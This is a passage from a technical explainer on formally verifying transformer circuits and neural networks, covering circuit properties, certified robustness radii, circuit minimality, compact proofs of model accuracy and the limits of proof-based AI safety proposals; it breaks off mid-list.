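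### Four properties of a circuit

Let C be the circuit, D the declared domain and T the set of candidate answers, such as the single and double quotation marks. Let d(C, x) be the candidate with the highest logit when C processes prompt x. Only tokens in T are compared, so a circuit that gave a comma a higher logit than either quotation mark could still pass.

The first property is agreement with a reference program P, a short piece of code that states the intended rule:

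for all x in D, d(C, x) = P(x).

Invariance requires the answer to stay the same when irrelevant content changes. Somani declares pairs of prompts that should have the same answer, for example two strings with the same opening mark but different text after it:

for all declared pairs (x, x'), d(C, x) = d(C, x').

If agreement holds and P gives the same answer to both prompts in each pair, invariance follows. Invariance is therefore a separate test only for a circuit that fails agreement.

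Edge necessity concerns the connections inside the circuit. Write C − e for the circuit with the contribution of edge e replaced by zero. Then

for every edge e in C, there is an x in D such that d(C − e, x) ≠ d(C, x).

A prompt whose answer changes is called a witness, and each edge needs only one. The property shows that no single edge can be removed without changing the answer to at least one prompt on the list. It doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest possible, because a different, smaller set of edges might do the same job.

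The fourth property, robustness, covers infinitely many cases even though the list of prompts is finite. After its last layer, a transformer has a list of numbers r(x) for the current token, from which it computes the logits. Somani requires the answer to stay the same when each of these numbers changes by at most ε:

for all x in D and all δ with every |δ_i| ≤ ε, the answer from r(x) + δ is the answer from r(x).

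These changes alter the model's final internal state, not the prompt, so robustness to them does not establish robustness to a typing error in the prompt, for example.

### How far the final state can move

In a model without normalization, each logit is a linear function of the final state, so the largest safe ε has an exact formula. Let u_y be the output weights of the winning answer y, and u_t those of a rival t. Ignoring constant terms, the margin between them is

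m = (u_y − u_t) · r(x).

Adding δ to the final state changes the margin by (u_y − u_t) · δ. The worst change moves every number by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. This subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute values of u_y − u_t, which mathematicians write as ‖u_y − u_t‖₁. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

ε < m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁.

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If there are several rivals, the smallest of their radii applies.

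Suppose the final state has three numbers, r = (1, 0.2, 0.2), with u_y = (2, 1, 0) and u_t = (1, 3, −1). The two logits are 2.2 and 1.4, so the margin is 0.8. The weights differ by (1, −2, 1), whose absolute values add up to 4, so the radius is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The worst change of that size turns r into (0.8, 0.4, 0), and both logits become exactly 2. If each number in r changes by at most 0.1, the margin stays at least 0.4.

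### The 8,000-parameter model

Somani first tested the four properties on the 8,000-parameter model described earlier, which has a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Training continued until the model chose the right candidate on every input in both tasks. Somani then extracted a circuit for each task and ran it on all 128 inputs to catch extraction mistakes before encoding it for a solver. Both the quotation circuit and the bracket circuit passed all four checks with normalization removed.

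Somani needed several attempts to install program heads, which choose positions by an explicit rule. When the altered model was trained only to give the right answers, it could learn to produce them without using the program's output. When training also involved removing individual heads, the behaviour could move into a new head. The method that worked trained the complete model and the isolated circuit together, with heads removed both individually and together. Even then, extracting the circuit again could reveal a new route that needed another round of training. The finished circuits passed all four checks.

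Somani accepted a program only if the model's final decisions stayed exactly right, and used how closely the program resembled the original attention pattern only for diagnosis. Different patterns can lead to the same answers. Conversely, a component can do its own job correctly but contribute to a wrong answer.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. The researchers trained transformers with a restricted design so that they could convert the finished networks into Python code. One network was supposed to list the distinct values in its input from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but its program returned 4, 4, 1.

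| Contribution to the second output | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The counting component correctly found four 4s. The learned weights on that count then reduced the score for 3 much more than the score for 4, which reversed their order. A proof that the component counts correctly would not have revealed this error.

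### Checking an explanation against a substitute network

Some circuits contain operations that a solver can't handle. For these, Somani trained a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to reproduce the circuit's behaviour, and checked a symbolic program against the surrogate instead. The query is

is there an x in D such that P(x) ≠ d(S, x)?

Here S is the surrogate. If no such x exists, the program and the surrogate agree on the whole domain. Extending this conclusion to the circuit also requires comparing the surrogate with the circuit on every input in D. Checking only a sample gives a weaker result.

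Exhaustive comparison matters because very different rules can agree on ordinary examples. A circuit that closes strings might copy the first quotation mark or the most recent one. Both rules give the same answer on `"hello`, but on `"it's` the first gives a double quotation mark and the second gives an apostrophe. The circuit could also be counting marks or relying on a pattern that happens to hold in a small domain.

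Somani searched for programs built from counters, switches, thresholds and small state machines.

| Task | Agreement on the examples used to choose the program | Result over the whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 100% | Refuted |
| Brackets | 100% | Proven |

The quotation program failed on a three-token prompt consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed the string with a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the surrogate both used a single one. The program's answer looks sensible, so the solver found an input on which the circuit departs from the rule a researcher would naturally attribute to it. No program of the permitted kind matched the circuit on the whole domain, though a program of some other kind might.

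A surrogate describes the circuit without changing the model, whereas an installed program head is part of the model and selects positions every time the model runs. Somani used program heads for the GPT-2-scale result.

### Circuits that failed on fresh prompts

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proof-based work on circuits still uses small models because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers. For instance, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies internal mechanisms over continuous neighbourhoods, but it demonstrates pruning with these certificates on a synthetic model with only 1,218 parameters. Somani's GPT-2-scale model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

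Somani first tried to find circuits that already existed in this model. Somani selected a small circuit using one set of prompts, the development prompts, and then tested it on fresh ones. Somani could not reuse a fresh set as a test after seeing its results, because repeated attempts would gradually fit the circuit to the test prompts.

Circuits that were right on every development prompt scored 247 out of 256, 255 out of 256 and 511 out of 512 on fresh prompts. A single failure refutes a claim about every prompt, even though 511 out of 512 would be an excellent score in most evaluations.

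After several bracket circuits had failed by one prompt, Somani changed the rule for choosing among candidate circuits and registered the change before the next test. The rule had been to choose the circuit with the fewest edges. Somani now ranked circuits first by their margin on their worst prompt, preferring the largest, and then by their number of edges. This makes sense if the failures come from prompts where the two possible answers have nearly equal logits.

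The quotation circuit still got one fresh prompt wrong under the new rule. The bracket circuit was right on every fresh prompt, but it contained all 144 of the model's heads. A circuit that includes every head doesn't show where the behaviour is located, and Somani doesn't count it as a success.

The two tasks differ only in their symbols, so a simple rule doesn't guarantee a small circuit in a trained model. The bracket result doesn't prove that every smaller circuit would fail, since Somani tested only the candidates that the extraction method produced.

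### Building a circuit instead of finding one

Somani then built a circuit that would be simple enough to verify. A search program looked for short rules that could replace the attention of selected heads. The rules could combine token identities, positions, and fixed distances between positions using "and", "or" and "not".

After the programs were installed, the model needed some adjustment, which Somani calls calibration. Only the learned weights that remain inside the program heads could change. A head in a model of this size has about 98,000 of these weights, out of roughly 124 million parameters. Somani froze all the other parameters and recorded a hash of each set, a short code computed from the data that would almost certainly change if the data did.

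Freezing the rest of the model prevents the rerouting that occurred in the small one. Calibration changes only the program heads, so setting their contributions to zero leaves the same network whether or not the model has been calibrated. The construction therefore guarantees that calibration can't create a new route around those heads.

The declared domain for the finished circuit consists of all 1,280 development and test prompts from the last search for quotation circuits, including the one that the best circuit had missed. Somani used all of these prompts to choose the programs, calibrate the weights, extract the circuit again and verify it, so the result is not evidence about unseen prompts.

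### Folding a prompt into exact arithmetic

The circuit that Somani extracted after calibration is a chain of three edges:

1. from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer
2. from that layer to a program head
3. from the program head to the logits.

A direct encoding would give the solver a variable for each internal value and two cases for each leaky ReLU. The first feed-forward layer in a GPT-2 of this size has 3,072 neurons, so the encoding would be large even for such a short chain.

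Somani avoids this by handling one prompt at a time, a technique called folding. Fixing the tokens also fixes the embeddings and the positions that the program head's rule selects. The verifier can then calculate each neuron's input as an exact fraction and check its sign. For example, if a neuron receives 3/4 − 1 = −1/4 and its leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 1/100, the output is −1/400, and the verifier can skip the positive case. If the input is exactly zero, both cases give zero, so the verifier can use either.

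Continuing in this way produces the logits as exact fractions. The verifier checks agreement by comparing the answer that has the largest logit with the program's answer, and checks invariance by comparing the answers for each declared pair. To test edge necessity, it repeats the calculation with each edge removed. For robustness, it treats the change to the final state as an unknown and applies the radius formula.

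To check the folding code, Somani also encoded eight of the prompts without folding, keeping all the internal variables and case distinctions, and the solver's results matched. The exact calculation applies to the exported weights, so it doesn't reproduce the rounding when the model runs on ordinary hardware.

### The verified circuit

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
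| Invariance | 1,280 of 1,280 checks |
| Edge necessity | 640 witnesses for each of the three edges |
| Robustness at ε = 0.01 | Proven for every prompt, with a smallest radius of 0.01515 |

Somani's whole verification took 66.61 seconds. A one-time calculation took about 16 seconds, and folding the prompts took the other 50 or so, at about 0.04 seconds each.

The 640 witnesses are weaker evidence than they seem, because any chain that solved this task would pass the test. The three edges form a single chain, so cutting any of them prevents information about the opening mark from reaching the output, and the circuit then gives the same answer to every prompt. If half the prompts need each kind of mark, that answer is wrong exactly 640 times, whichever edge is cut. Testing edge necessity would be more informative for a circuit with several parallel routes, where one might be unnecessary.

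The robustness result depends on the scale of the values. When Somani removed normalization, the values near the model's output had a measured standard deviation of about 0.303. A change of 0.01 is about 3% of that, although the values within the isolated circuit may have a different scale. On the most vulnerable prompt, the worst change of that size would reduce the margin by about two thirds.

### The model without the selected heads

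Somani also tested how much the complete model depends on the two heads chosen for this circuit. Removing them left all but 24 of the 1,280 decisions (1.9%) intact.

This result is compatible with edge necessity because one test removes components from the isolated circuit and the other removes them from the complete model. In the isolated circuit, the program head is on the only route to the output. In the complete model, the other 142 heads and all the feed-forward layers remain, and together they can nearly always produce the right answer. The solver can't detect these alternative routes because its encoding contains only the circuit.

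Calibration didn't create the alternatives, for the reason given above, so they come from the original training. They limit how engineers can use the circuit. If an engineer disabled the program heads to stop the model from matching quotation marks, the model would still choose the right mark on 98% of these prompts. The proof shows that the circuit can do the task alone, but the removal test suggests that the model can usually do it without the circuit.

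Somani keeps the proofs separate from the measurements, and the evidence for each statement differs.

| Basis | Statement |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | The three-edge circuit has all four properties on the 1,280 prompts |
| Freezing the other weights | Calibration created no new route around the program heads |
| Measurement | 1,256 decisions survive without the two selected heads |
| Not claimed | Anything about unmodified GPT-2, unseen prompts, the full vocabulary or the smallest possible circuit |

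### Whether running the prompts would have been enough

The 1,280 prompts can be checked without a solver, by running the circuit on each one and looking at the answers. Checking edge necessity would take three more runs per prompt, each with a different edge removed, bringing the total to 5,120. Checking invariance needs no extra runs, because it compares answers from the first runs.

This objection is correct for the first three properties of the GPT-2-scale circuit, as it was for agreement on the 128-input tasks. Somani reports that the final comparisons took no measurable solver time, because folding had already reduced the problem to arithmetic. Running examples can't settle robustness, because the final state can change in infinitely many ways. But the circuit's last step is linear, so the radius formula can settle it with one division per rival answer, and a solver isn't needed here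 either.

If two logits were nearly equal, rounding in an ordinary run could decide which one was larger. Exact fractions remove that doubt for the exported circuit. A solver contributed more in the small model, where it had to handle products inside attention and check whether a change to the final state could cross into another linear piece.

Enumeration also has an advantage over a solver, because it runs the program itself instead of analyzing a translation into logic. Lee and colleagues used a solver to look for errors in their learned programs, and accepted a counterexample only after running the program on it. When the solver found no error, they still had to either establish that the translation matched the program or run the program on every input.

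Their results show that an exhaustive check can find errors that testing missed. One program had to report how many times each value occurs in a sequence of up to seven values, chosen from six symbols. It scored 100% on its sampled test set, but the solver found that it failed on a sequence of seven 4s. The program counted seven correctly but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven, so its list of possible answers stopped at six.

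Lee and colleagues then ran another program with the same configuration on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors. A uniform random sample of 1,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 88% of the time. Each error involved a value that appeared six or seven times, so they added training examples with large counts and retrained five networks, all of which gave the right answer on every input.

This domain includes every sequence that fits a simple rule, so it contains cases nobody thought to write down. Somani's 1,280 prompts come from a fixed set of templates, and the claim doesn't cover strings that fit none of them. But a rule-based domain can quickly become too large to run in full. Allowing up to 20 values instead of seven would give about 4 × 10^15 sequences, which would take 140 years to run at a million per second. A solver is more promising for domains of that size because it doesn't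 have to go through the sequences one at a time, but Lee and colleagues report that the computation needed for verification limited their own checks to small domains.

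## From a verified component to a claim about the whole model

Somani's proof is about a circuit with three edges, but anyone who uses the model runs all of it. Applying a component's property to the model takes an argument like this:

1. The component has the property on every input in the domain.
2. The component's output matches the model's output on every input in the domain.
3. Nothing outside the component changes the outcome.
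4. Therefore the model has the property, and has it because of the component.

If the match is exact, the first two statements are enough to prove that the model has the property. If the outputs can differ by up to δ, the component must meet the property with at least δ to spare. The third statement is needed for the conclusion's other claim, about the cause, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor or disable a behaviour through the component.

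### Two paths to one output

Suppose a model receives a number x between 0 and 1 and brakes if its output y is positive. The output is the sum of two paths:

- a = 1 + x
- b = −max(0, 6x − 3)

A researcher isolates the first path by setting b to zero. On its own, this component always outputs at least 1, so it always brakes.

| x | a | b | y = a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
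| 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The component matches the model exactly up to x = 0.5. Above 0.5, the second statement fails, and from x = 0.8 the model no longer brakes. Tests on inputs below 0.5 would not reveal this.

If we change the second path to b = 1 + x and let the output be the larger of a and b, the component matches the model everywhere, so the model always brakes. But the third statement is false, because removing a doesn't change the model's output. The quote-closing circuit has the same limitation, since the model usually picks the right mark without it.

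The component's output also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the other path. This substitution is called patching. In the first model, the average of b over the domain is −0.75. Substituting this average instead of zero turns the component into x + 0.25, which gives 0.45 at x = 0.2, while the model gives 1.2.

### Running the circuit and the model side by side

Hadad and colleagues prove the second statement over continuous regions by joining the circuit and the model into one network, as described earlier. They call this a siamese encoding. A circuit C is *input-robust* for a model f if

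for all x in D, |C(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

Here D is a set of small boxes around known inputs, and the components outside the circuit have fixed values.

A verifier needs to use the fact that the two copies share an input. In the braking example, both outputs range from 1 to 1.5 when x is between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that bounded them separately could conclude only that they differ by at most 0.5. Linear bounds describe both as 1 + x, so their difference is exactly zero.

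Some verifiers specialize in such comparisons. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that splits on relations between neurons in the two copies instead of on single neurons. It solved 67 problems on ACAS Xu, while two methods that split on single neurons solved 9 and 12. However, those two methods solved more problems on small colour photographs.

Hadad and colleagues used the encoding to search for circuits. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through the components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the remaining circuit still matches the model. One version tests the match on three sample images, while the other removes a component only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proves the match on boxes around those images. They ran both versions at least 100 times per dataset and then used the verifier to check the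 circuits from the sampling version.

| Dataset | Components in the network | Circuit size, sampled → proven | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time for the proven version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 72 | 16.5 → 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 → 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 → 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 → 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

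The sampling version took less than a second on every dataset. The proven version's circuits were all robust by design, because it keeps any component it can't prove safe to remove. The more informative result is that a few extra components were enough to make the match provable.

In Hadad and colleagues' tests on the taxiing network, reducing the permitted change from 0.005 to 0.001 raised the robust share of sampled circuits from 9.5% to 62.2%. These results don't support their claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits. Larger boxes do make it harder to find a small circuit. When each pixel of a digit could vary by 0.05, the proven circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

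For classifiers, the main experiments compare only the correct class's logit, with a tolerance of 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. This does not prove that the circuit and the model predict the same class. Suppose the model's logits are 5 for the correct class and 4 for another class, while the circuit's are 4 and 4.5. The correct class's logit differs by only 1, but the circuit predicts the other class.

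In another test on digits, Hadad and colleagues required the winning class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin. Under this condition, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The proven circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones. These figures are more relevant to the model's decisions than those for the logit.

### Letting the rest of the network vary

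Input robustness keeps everything outside the circuit at fixed values. Patching robustness does the reverse, keeping the circuit's input fixed while the other components take any values they could have on nearby inputs:

for each reference input x and every z in a region around it, |C(x, with the rest taken from z) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

In the first braking model, when x = 0.2 and z ranges from 0 to 1, the first path stays at 1.2 while the second can fall to −3, so the model's output can be anywhere from −1.8 to 1.2. If z stays below 0.5, the second path is always zero, so the model's output equals the first path's output.

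To check this property, Hadad and colleagues again use two copies of the network, but give them separate inputs, z and x. Extra connections carry the activations of the non-circuit components from the copy processing z into the copy processing x.

| Dataset | Robust after patching with zero | Robust after patching with averages | Time for proven circuits | Size of proven circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
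| Small colour photographs | 46.4% | 33.3% | 5,409 s | 65.6 of 72 |
| Handwritten digits | 58.0% | 55.7% | 715 s | 17.0 of 34 |
| Traffic signs | 38.0% | 40.5% | 2,907 s | 34.3 of 48 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 57.1% | 63.3% | 176 s | 5.4 of 8 |

The percentages leave out circuits that the verifier could not settle in time, which were 31% of the circuits for photographs. The proven circuits for photographs contain 91% of the network's filters, so they do little to narrow down where the behaviour is located.

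Patching robustness only partly supports the third statement. It limits how much nearby changes in the rest of the network can disturb the circuit, but it may not detect a backup path. In the second braking model, for example, the output is the larger of two identical paths. If z stays within 0.01 of x, patching changes the output by at most 0.01, so the component passes even though the model doesn't need it. To find the backup, researchers need to run the opposite test, removing the component and keeping the rest.

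### What counts as the smallest circuit

The whole network always matches itself, so a match is informative only if the circuit leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues define four increasingly strict kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a small logical network. It has two input bits, x1 and x2, and combines six components with XOR, which returns 1 when two bits differ:

- v1 = x2
- v2 and v3 both equal x1
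- v4 and v5 both equal x1 XOR x2
- v6 = 0

Any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. The network's output is therefore always x2.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the match | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | v1, v2, v3 |
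| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit v1, v2, v3 passes the second test because removing only v2 leaves nothing to cancel v3. But removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which gives the right output on its own.

Hadad and colleagues use v1 to v5 as the example for the first row and mistakenly say that this circuit meets no stricter definition. The circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components changes the output. All six components make a better example because v6 can be removed without any effect.

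Somani's edge-necessity test applies local minimality to connections. In a circuit with parallel routes, it could miss a pair of connections that cancel each other.

Neurons can also cancel in this way. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one term changes the output, so an algorithm that tries one removal at a time keeps all three. Removing the first two together leaves x, which is the same as the original output.

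If adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match, a condition called monotonicity, the one-at-a-time algorithm always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if a match means both input and patching robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and any combination of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input.

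The last requirement is hard to meet. In the network above, the two cancelling neurons always have the same value, so one can never be 0 while the other is 1. Neurons in the same layer usually have the same inputs, so there is little reason to expect every combination of their values to be possible.

When monotonicity holds, a verifier can also calculate a lower limit on circuit size. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks the match. Every matching circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are {p, q} and {r, s}, the circuit needs at least two components. On the digit classifier, Hadad and colleagues checked groups of up to three neurons, of which there are 6,579. Some circuits found by the simpler algorithm were as small as this limit allows.

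### Joining proofs about parts

Engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they divide the model into parts and prove a contract for each. A contract is a guarantee about the part's output that holds if its input meets an assumption. If each part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption, the proofs combine into a proof about the whole model.

The chained tent map from earlier is an ideal case. Each copy has the contract "if the input is between 0 and 1, so is the output". Proving this for one copy therefore proves it for a chain of any length.

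A contract can also leave out information needed for the proof about the next part. In the small network with y = h1 + h2, a guarantee that each neuron is between 0 and 2 proves only y ≤ 4, as shown earlier. Proving y ≤ 2.5 requires a stronger guarantee about the two neurons together, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2.5, which is the property to be proven. Dividing the network makes each proof smaller, but someone has to find contracts that are true and strong enough to prove the property for the whole network.

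The same reasoning can connect a whole network to the machine it controls. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) separates the argument into two claims:

- The network meets a specification.
- Any function that meets the specification makes the whole system safe.

A neural network verifier proves the first claim, and a person proves the second in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the proof. A language called Vehicle translates the specification for both tools. The paper mentions only one earlier attempt to verify such systems this way, by Teuber and colleagues.

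In the earlier lane example, the vehicle moves from x to x + f(x) and must stay within 2 units of the centre. On the right side of the lane, where x is positive, the specification could be

−1.5x ≤ f(x) ≤ −0.5x,

with the mirror image on the left. The next position is then between −0.5x and 0.5x, so the distance at least halves at every step. This second proof applies to any controller that meets the specification. If engineers retrain the network, they need to repeat only the first proof.

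Contracts are harder to write for a circuit inside a transformer. Attention heads and feed-forward layers all add their outputs to the same list of numbers, so a contract for one head has to allow for whatever the other heads and layers add.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a different approach. They prove a statement about the whole model from the start and use an explanation of how it works to make the proof shorter. Their statements have the form

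accuracy over all inputs ≥ b,

so the proof can succeed even if the model gets some inputs wrong.

In the Max-of-K task with K = 4, a small transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and returns the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. Running a model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 models trained from different random starting points.

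A shorter proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates accuracy, whatever the model's weights. The second is a record of that calculation on the particular model, and the length of this record counts as the length of the proof.

Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 63 gets roughly 41 times as much weight as 60.

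The first shortcut relies on the structure of attention. For the input 10, 60, 63, 5, the last position produces the answer, so the proof treats its number, 5, separately. The calculation checks simpler inputs instead of the original. These contain 63, 5 and at most one other number, which must be 10 or 60. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. The calculation therefore needs to consider at most 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, although it also has to check how often the third one appears. If the model fails on a simpler input, the calculation counts every input that depends on it as wrong, which can make the bound too low.

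Shorter proofs assume the worst value for each part of the calculation separately instead of checking combinations of three numbers. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes u and another contributes −u, where u is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by grouping terms that depend on the same number.

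| Proof | Estimated arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Check only pairs, with regrouping | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Check only pairs, without regrouping | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 loses 25 more percentage points.

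The savings have little practical value for this task, because brute force is feasible and gives the exact answer. On a processor that performs 10^13 operations per second, 2^47 operations take about 14 seconds. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could run everything. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether understanding a model can replace computation. For this model it can, but the bound is somewhat less accurate.

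### A proof as a test of an explanation

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to compare two explanations of one kind of network. Each network receives two ways of rearranging five objects and must compute the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

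Earlier researchers had explained such networks through cosets, which are groups of related rearrangements that some neurons treat alike. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed explanation based on symmetries in the weights. To test an explanation, they build an idealized model that follows it exactly, and then calculate two numbers for each input:

- how far the right answer is ahead of every other answer in the idealized model
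- how much the real model could reduce that lead.

If the lead is larger than the largest possible reduction, the real model must be right. For example, if the lead is 5 and the reduction is at most 3, the right answer still leads by at least 2. In the symmetry-based idealized model, the lead is the same for every input, so one run is enough to calculate it.

Across 100 trained networks, the symmetry-based proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. The accuracy bound was 0% for roughly half of the networks, which brought the average down to 50.4%. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

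Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their explanation. Among the remaining 55, the average bound was 91.7%. The failed proofs led them to differences they might otherwise have missed.

A low bound doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because the researcher may have made an unnecessarily pessimistic assumption when turning the explanation into a calculation. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset explanation describes real features of the networks. But when they ran the usual ablation-style tests on a network for which that explanation could not be correct, the results still supported it. An incorrect explanation is much less likely to yield a tight bound than to pass such tests.

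In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare compact proofs with three other interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They judge compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Their argument is conceptual and adds no new experimental evidence. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs.

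### How unexplained errors add up

An explanation rarely covers everything in a network. The small leftover values may have almost no effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose 1,000 leftover terms are each either 0.001 or −0.001. Their sum is typically about 0.03 in magnitude if the signs are random, but it reaches 1 in the worst case, when the signs all match.

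Even the small Max-of-K models have this problem. In the table of attention scores, the pattern "more attention to larger numbers" is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern, so that pattern alone approximates the table with little error. But the model computes the table by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting proof gave no useful guarantee about accuracy.

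More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a compact proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activations at many layers with one shared list of features. The error bound grows from layer to layer as

new bound = K × previous bound + error added at this layer,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound after 12 layers is about 410.

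The paper tests crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds are useful within some single layers, but for the whole model they are too loose to guarantee anything. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to let one feature dominate each neuron. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer then preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features had recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A method that automates proof-writing would remove the need to analyse each model by hand, but it doesn't yet produce a usable proof for a model of this size.

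Researchers could also change the network. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross mentions projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the leftover noise. These would produce another form of the network that is easier to verify, but the proof would apply only to the altered network.

Another option is to give up worst-case proofs. The Alignment Research Center funded the Max-of-K research but considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". It sees the work as a step towards mathematical explanations that don't have to be proofs. In such an explanation, one could assume that the 1,000 small terms are unrelated unless there is evidence otherwise, and estimate their sum as 0.03. The estimate may be reasonable, but it could be badly wrong if training or an attacker has aligned the terms' signs.

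### Proofs about large AI systems

Some researchers want to use formal proofs to make much more capable AI systems safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. The argument for safety would then be:

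1. The specification rules out the harms that people want to prevent.
2. The world model is accurate enough that what is safe in the model is safe in reality.
3. The verifier can prove that the system meets the specification in the world model.
4. Therefore the system won't cause those harms.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) respond to the concern that the third statement can't be proved in practice. They argue that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a powerful AI system could search for the proof while people rely only on a small, simple proof checker. They also suggest extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

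This would make it unnecessary to trust the AI system that finds the proof, but a proof of manageable length still has to exist. A false property of a ReLU network always has a short certificate, as described earlier, but a true property probably doesn't always have one. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, the proofs of some true properties grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size, and no AI system could shorten them. Like NP-hardness, this result is about the worst case, so trained networks might still have short proofs. The evidence so far comes from very small models, and even there the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

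If engineers extract code from the network and deploy it instead, a mismatch between the verified component and the model no longer matters, but the code must perform well enough to replace the network. For the quotation task, Somani's search found no simple program that matched the circuit on every input in a small domain.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, focuses on the world model. A proof is only as reliable as the mathematical description it is about, and Dickson argues that no one can describe the physical world in enough detail to prove that the most serious threats won't occur.

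For some systems, a proof can allow for an imperfect world model. In the lane example, suppose wind can push the vehicle sideways by up to 1 unit per step. The controller at least halves the distance from the centre, so a vehicle that starts within 2 units of the centre ends the step within 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 units. The proof needs only an upper limit on the wind, not an exact forecast. If the wind can push the vehicle by 1.2 units, the vehicle can reach 2.2 units from the centre and leave the lane.

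Engineers can measure wind and choose a cautious limit. The equivalent for a system that advises millions of people is much less clear. A world model would have to set bounds on how those people might respond and use the information. Under a very cautious model, almost any answer would count as potentially harmful, so no useful system could pass.

The first statement has a similar difficulty. A rule for ACAS Xu compares five numbers, but no known formula identifies every text that would help someone build a weapon. A second network could judge the text, but the proof would then depend on that network's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

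These objections are strongest against proofs of general safety. A narrow guarantee may not require a proof about the network. In the lane example, engineers could add a few lines of code that replace any output outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. The steering would then meet the specification with any network, as long as the code received the correct position. This works because the specification is a simple formula that a program can check at every step. A similar program could prevent an AI agent from writing to certain files, but it could not check whether the agent's advice is harmful.

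## What a "proven" verdict depends on

Even a proof about the whole network may not describe the program that people run. There are three possible gaps between the two:

- The proof may be about exact real numbers, while computers round.
- The verifier's method may be correct on paper while its code has a bug.
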